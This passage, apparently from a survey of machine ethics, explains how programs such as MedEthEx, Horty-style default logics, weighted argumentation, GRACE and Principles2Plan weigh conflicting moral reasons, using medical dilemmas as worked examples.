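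Yaacov describes a 2025 system by Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan that combines moral perspectives. It lists the possible ways to carry out a task, scores each from five perspectives with a short explanation, and adds up the scores. It then looks for an action that completes the task well and has a high combined score. Yaacov thinks this copes better with moral diversity than most earlier work in machine ethics, but objects that such aggregation flattens the moral landscape. The scores affect how the agent pursues its goal, but not whether it should pursue it. Suppose the task is to launch a weather balloon, and every launch site would destroy a village's only source of clean water. A system that has to choose a site will still find one with the best combined score. A designer could add "do not launch" to the options, but the system would then have to score abandoning the task on the same scale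 as the loss of the water.

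## Can a program weigh the reasons behind the principles instead?

Rankings, votes and averages begin after each principle has judged the action, when much of the detail is already lost. A program could instead combine the considerations behind the principles and reach a verdict only at the end. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) apply the objection of Cointe and colleagues to the eight-principle framework of 2017. They cite the philosopher W. D. Ross for the view that any single-principle theory, such as act utilitarianism, is bound to fail.

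Ross proposed seven "prima facie duties" in 1930. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action, but a stronger duty can override it, so one duty alone doesn't determine whether an action is permissible. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass an accident on the way, I have a duty to keep my promise and a duty to help. Helping is the stronger duty, so I should stop. The promise still counts, so I owe my friend an explanation. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so a programmer who wants to use his theory has to find one.

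### Learning a rule from cases

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen tried to make ethics computable, partly to prevent harm by increasingly autonomous machines. Their program MedEthEx advises health-care workers on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment the worker recommended and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

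The program uses duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in the field. The three relevant here are respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient intends it, understands the illness and treatment well enough, and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

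MedEthEx scores each action on each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses a drug partly because she is in pain, and would suffer some harm without it. The scores might be:

| Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 | +2 |

The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples, to learn which differences make one action better than the other. With these duties and scores, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The designers gave the program four of them with the correct answers, and reversed the two actions in each to get four examples of wrong answers. The program starts from the rule that every action is better than every other, which covers all eight examples.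 It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers every right answer and no wrong one.

The rule it learned was to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient at all or cost her a great benefit. This rule also gave the correct answers in the other 14 cases. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, and severe harms and losses score −2 against +2, two clauses express it:

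```
supersedes(A,B) :- diff(nonmaleficence,A,B,N), N >= 1,
                   diff(autonomy,A,B,M), M >= -2.
supersedes(A,B) :- diff(beneficence,A,B,N), N >= 3,
                   diff(autonomy,A,B,M), M >= -2.
```

`supersedes(A,B)` means action A is ethically preferable to action B. For the patient in pain, the first clause applies, so the worker should try again. If her refusal had been fully autonomous, the difference in autonomy would have been −3, and neither clause would have applied.

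Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted scores and choosing the action with the highest sum, but no fixed weights would reproduce the rule it learned. For a minor harm (a difference of 2) to outweigh a partly autonomous refusal (−2), nonmaleficence would need a greater weight than autonomy. A severe harm (4) would then also outweigh a fully autonomous refusal (−3), and the worker would have to press the patient, whereas the learned rule has the worker accept the refusal. The program began with duties that can outweigh one another, but the rule it learned in effect puts a fully autonomous refusal ahead of any harm.

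The designers reused the rule in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take to happen. The scores for reminding the patient rise as the hours pass, and EthEl issues a reminder once the rule favours it. If the patient ignores the reminder and the scores keep rising, EthEl eventually notifies the doctor.

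*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) turned the method into a general tool that builds up a principle for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists, who supply cases and judge them. Anderson and Anderson checked the results with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a program's choices with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%.

### What the choice of cases decides

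A learned rule depends heavily on the cases behind it, and a single case can change it. In Dyoub and colleagues' own program, a customer service chatbot, a trainer enters possible answers and labels each one ethical or unethical. One unethical answer tells customers that they will become fat without the product, which plays on their emotions and spreads a false belief. In the next case, an answer plays on emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer labels it ethical. The program learns that the false belief was the problem. Without that case, the examples would not have shown which of the two features made the earlier answer wrong.

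The label on that one case was a questionable moral decision. Dyoub and colleagues write that manipulating customers by evoking fear or sadness is unethical, but the rules their program learned permit it as long as the answer has supporting evidence and spreads no false belief.

MedEthEx's designers took the correct answers from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists agreed with them. The 14 correct answers therefore show that the rule matches those judgments, but not whether the judgments are right. The designers do see some independent support in Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

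Such a rule also may not carry over to other dilemmas. Suppose the doctor with the three experimental treatments applies the two clauses above. Alpha kills 20 patients and Gamma kills 30, so they might score −1 and −2 on nonmaleficence. Alpha cures 15 and Gamma cures 50, so they might score −1 and +2 on beneficence. The treatments don't differ in autonomy. Alpha is then preferable under the first clause, and Gamma under the second. The clauses worked for refusals because accepting a refusal never scored higher than trying again on nonmaleficence or beneficence, so those two duties never conflicted.

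New training cases could repair the rule, but somebody would have to know the right answers to them. The website Machine Ethics, which presents the Andersons' projects, says the first step is to find cases on which people generally agree. But people are most likely to want a program's help with cases on which they disagree. The eight principles of Berreby and colleagues don't all give the same verdict on Alpha and Gamma, and many ethicists would disagree about them too.

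MedEthEx's designers reply that a machine's ethics can't be more complete than accepted ethical theory. They think consistency matters more than completeness, and they allow for new duties or finer scores whenever two cases differ morally but get the same scores. This is a fair defence of a program that decides when to remind someone about her pills, but it gives the doctor no way to choose a treatment. Still, the method produces a rule that people can read and dispute. The designers believe nobody had stated this rule before, although ethicists' judgments already implied it.

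### Reasons with priorities

MedEthEx learns a rule for balancing duties without representing how one consideration defeats another. The philosopher John Horty works on that question in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). Horty treats a reason for an action as the premise of a default rule, which tolerates exceptions. His theories have three parts: facts, defaults and a priority order on the defaults. For the patient who refuses treatment, two defaults might be:

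```
r1:  she refuses the treatment         ->  accept her refusal
r2:  she will come to serious harm     ->  try again
priority:  r2 above r1
```

A default is triggered when its premise is true. Another triggered default defeats it if that default has a higher priority and supports an incompatible action. If the patient refuses and faces serious harm, both defaults are triggered, r2 defeats r1, and the worker should try again. If she refuses but faces no serious harm, only r1 is triggered, and the worker should accept the refusal. A defeated reason stays in the theory and can prevail in a later case, as Ross's overridden duties can.

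If neither default has priority, neither defeats the other. The logic then allows two resolutions, one in which the worker acts on r1 and one in which she acts on r2. A program can conclude that she should do one or the other, but it can't determine which.

This resembles ranking whole principles, but it ranks individual reasons instead. Unlike a principle such as double effect, which applies to every action, a reason matters only when its premise is true, and priorities can differ from one pair of reasons to the next. Horty also lets further defaults set these priorities. One default might place the refusal above the harm when the refusal expresses a lifelong conviction. As with context-dependent rankings, two such defaults can conflict and need a further priority between them.

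Some conflicts can be resolved without priorities, because one fact can stop another from being a reason at all. Philosophers call this undercutting. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the example of a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. A refusal normally counts against treatment because it expresses the patient's own decision, but this refusal doesn't, so only the reason for treatment remains and there is no need to rank autonomy against survival. A program that only compared the strength of the two reasons would miss this, unless the programmer had already lowered the score for autonomy.

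Reasons can also support each other. In the basic version of Horty's account, only a single default of higher priority can defeat another default, so several minor reasons can't together defeat a major one. Adding up their strengths would allow this but would often be a mistake. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) gives a new chef and excellent reviews as two reasons to dine at a restaurant. If the reviews are excellent because of the new chef, the second reason adds little to the first. The paper treats how reasons accumulate as a separate topic from weights and priorities.

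### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation also starts from conflicting considerations, but it works with whole arguments. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version, a program receives a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It then looks for sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. The set is commonly required to be stable, meaning that no argument in it attacks another and every argument outside it is attacked by at least one inside.

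Take the feverish patient again, with three arguments:

- A: She refused, so respect for autonomy requires that we not treat her.
- B: She may die, so beneficence requires that we treat her.
- C: She is too confused to make an autonomous decision.

A and B attack each other, and C attacks A. The only stable set contains B and C, so the doctor should treat her. Without C, A alone and B alone are both stable sets, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

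Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, add weights to a version of this method in which each argument is a short logical derivation. Ethical principles enter as assumptions, which other arguments can attack. The facts of the case can't come under attack, but they have weights. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient in poor health who refuses it. With shorter names, the main rules are:

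```
give      :- risk, beneficence.
dont_give :- refuses, autonomy.
against_autonomy    :- give, refuses.
against_beneficence :- dont_give, risk.
```

The first two lines connect each principle with an action. The last two create the attacks, since giving medicine to someone who refuses it counts against autonomy, and withholding it from someone at risk counts against beneficence. If the patient doesn't refuse, the robot can give her the medicine and satisfy both principles. If she does refuse, there are two stable sets, one for each principle.

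The weights come from a separate program that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. It calculates the risk to the patient from ratings of her condition. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 7 out of 10 and a refusal of strength 9. The weight of an attack is the smallest weight among the facts in the attacking argument. A user can set an "inconsistency budget", and the program may ignore attacks that fit within it.

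An example with three abstract arguments shows how this changes which attacks succeed. Suppose that a attacks b with a weight of 2, b attacks c with a weight of 1, and c attacks a with a weight of 4. With a budget of 0, no set is stable. With a budget of 1, the program may ignore the attack on c, so the set of b and c becomes stable. With a budget of 2, it may instead ignore the attack on b, so the set of a and b also becomes stable. A larger budget can add stable sets but never removes one, because the program does not have to use the whole budget.

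In the patient's case, the argument against autonomy and the argument against beneficence both use the risk and the refusal, so each attack weighs 7. The weights would be equal whatever the two numbers were. With a budget of 0, both original answers remain. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore both attacks and finds a third answer, which keeps both principles but recommends both giving the medicine and not giving it, and the robot can't do both.

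Baldi and colleagues get their advice by comparing the strength of the refusal with the size of the risk, which has little to do with which attacks succeed. In every answer where it appears, giving the medicine has a weight of 7, and not giving it has a weight of 9, so they "slightly" recommend not giving it. They deliberately put no weights on the principles, but the refusal matters here only through autonomy and the risk only through beneficence. Comparing 9 with 7 therefore has much the same effect as weighting the principles.

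The advice is also sensitive to the risk figure. Elsewhere in the paper, a patient with the same ratings, 90% for the severity of her condition and 80% for reduced mental capacity, gets a risk of 95%. With that figure, giving the medicine would weigh 9.5 and the recommendation would reverse. Her reduced mental capacity also raises the risk without weakening the refusal, whereas MedEthEx would treat such a refusal as less than fully autonomous and advise the worker to try again.

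Baldi and colleagues want the program to lay out the conflict, show what each answer would sacrifice, and leave the decision to a human operator, who can overrule its advice. Two answers are acceptable for that purpose, but not for a robot acting alone.

Argumentation may also become unwieldy in larger cases. Dyoub and colleagues report that Marek Sergot, a co-inventor of the event calculus, thought an earlier argumentation-based representation of a dilemma about people with diabetes didn't work well and wouldn't scale. He wrote an alternative in ASP that uses conditional commands with exceptions. Baldi and colleagues have not yet analysed the computational complexity of their own method.

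### Reasons beside a language model

Some of the newest designs combine explicit reasons with systems that learn from data. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object that most artificial agents mix moral requirements and practical goals in one opaque decision process. Their design, GRACE, has three modules. A moral module uses Horty's defaults to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can contain a language model, chooses the most useful action of a permitted type. A guard then checks the chosen action and can block it.

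Their example is an imaginary AI therapist that begins with two defaults, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the patient's wishes taking priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy default forbids the therapist to share it, and the therapist does nothing. A "moral advisor", perhaps a human overseer or a committee of experts, then objects that the therapist should have reported the danger. The moral module adds a third default, to report a foreseeable risk of harm, and ranks it above the privacy default.

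When the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene, it triggers all three defaults. Reporting the danger now has priority over privacy but not over the patient's wishes, because the advisor's correction ranked the new default above only those triggered in the first case. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or following his wish. The decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how likely he is to hurt himself or how well each option serves the therapy.

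The priorities thus depend on the order in which cases arise. If the message with the request had come first and the advisor had objected to the therapist's silence, the new default would have gone above both others. The advisor can correct the priorities later, but only after the therapist has made a questionable choice. Until then, the module that pursues practical goals also settles a moral conflict, although GRACE was designed to keep those two tasks apart. A designer could avoid this by sending unresolved conflicts to a person, at least when there is time.

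Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept programs, one for agents that learn from rewards and one for language models. They are still developing a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents follow it, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers.

Farjami and colleagues tested a narrower task. A language model translates an ethical argument into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times. Of the 103 examples, 47 involve reasoning typical of bioethics, such as conflicts between prima facie reasons. The best combination of model and logic, GPT-4o with a deontic logic called KD, produced a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 examples (77.67%).

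KD contains the axiom D, under which two obligations can't conflict. This doesn't have to be a problem if the explanation resolves the conflict among reasons before deriving any obligation, as with the feverish patient. But a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises and the explanation. If the explanation had included the claim that autonomy outweighs survival, the prover could have verified the opposite conclusion just as well.

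*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model at an earlier stage, to turn broad principles into specific rules. A user describes a planning problem, such as the route of a self-driving car, and names principles such as beneficence or privacy. The model proposes rules for that situation and explains each one. Beneficence might justify an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs a doctor, but not for one on a leisure trip. The user can edit, add or delete rules, and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then writes code for the rules, which the user checks. A conventional planner treats ethical features as penalties and looks for a plan with a low total penalty. The screen shows this plan next to one made without the rules.

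In a test of an earlier version of the method with a DeepSeek model, the rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and code was generated successfully in 82.2% of cases. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Neither figure measures whether the rules are morally sound, and the researchers report no study of how well users catch bad rules. Users need some knowledge of planning code, which many doctors and carers don't have.

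The language model drafts the rules, but the user supplies the weights as ratings from 1 to 5. How the software converts these ratings into costs determines whether several minor features can outweigh a major one. When two plans have the same cost, the planner will normally still return only one, and its choice has no ethical basis.

### When reasons are equal or cannot be compared

When two reasons are equally strong, the program can pick either option. The choice is harder when nobody can say that one reason is stronger or that the two are equal. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different moral objectives, like rival moral theories, usually have no common scale. They therefore prefer to keep the objectives separate and discard an option only if another does better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest.

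In the medical example, this rule discards none of the treatments, because each treatment that cures more patients also kills more. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that such a method leaves the final choice open. They sketch a component that would first enforce absolute constraints and then choose between a virtue-based and a utilitarian policy depending on the context, but they haven't tested it. A constraint against using deaths as a means would remove Gamma, but the program would still have to choose between Alpha and Beta.

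Programs with numerical weights can't represent reasons that can't be compared, because one total is always greater than, less than or equal to another. If a death counts as 3.5 cures, Alpha and Gamma tie at −55. One more cured patient under Gamma would break the tie, and an act utilitarian would have to choose Gamma. That would be right if the two treatments had been equally good. But a doctor who finds them impossible to compare may be no closer to a decision after learning that Gamma cures 51 patients instead of 50.

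Horty's priority order can represent this doctor's position, because it can leave two reasons unranked and keep them unranked even when one becomes slightly stronger. The program then returns both options. To get a single answer, a programmer must add a priority between the two reasons, but the doctor has said she doesn't know of one.
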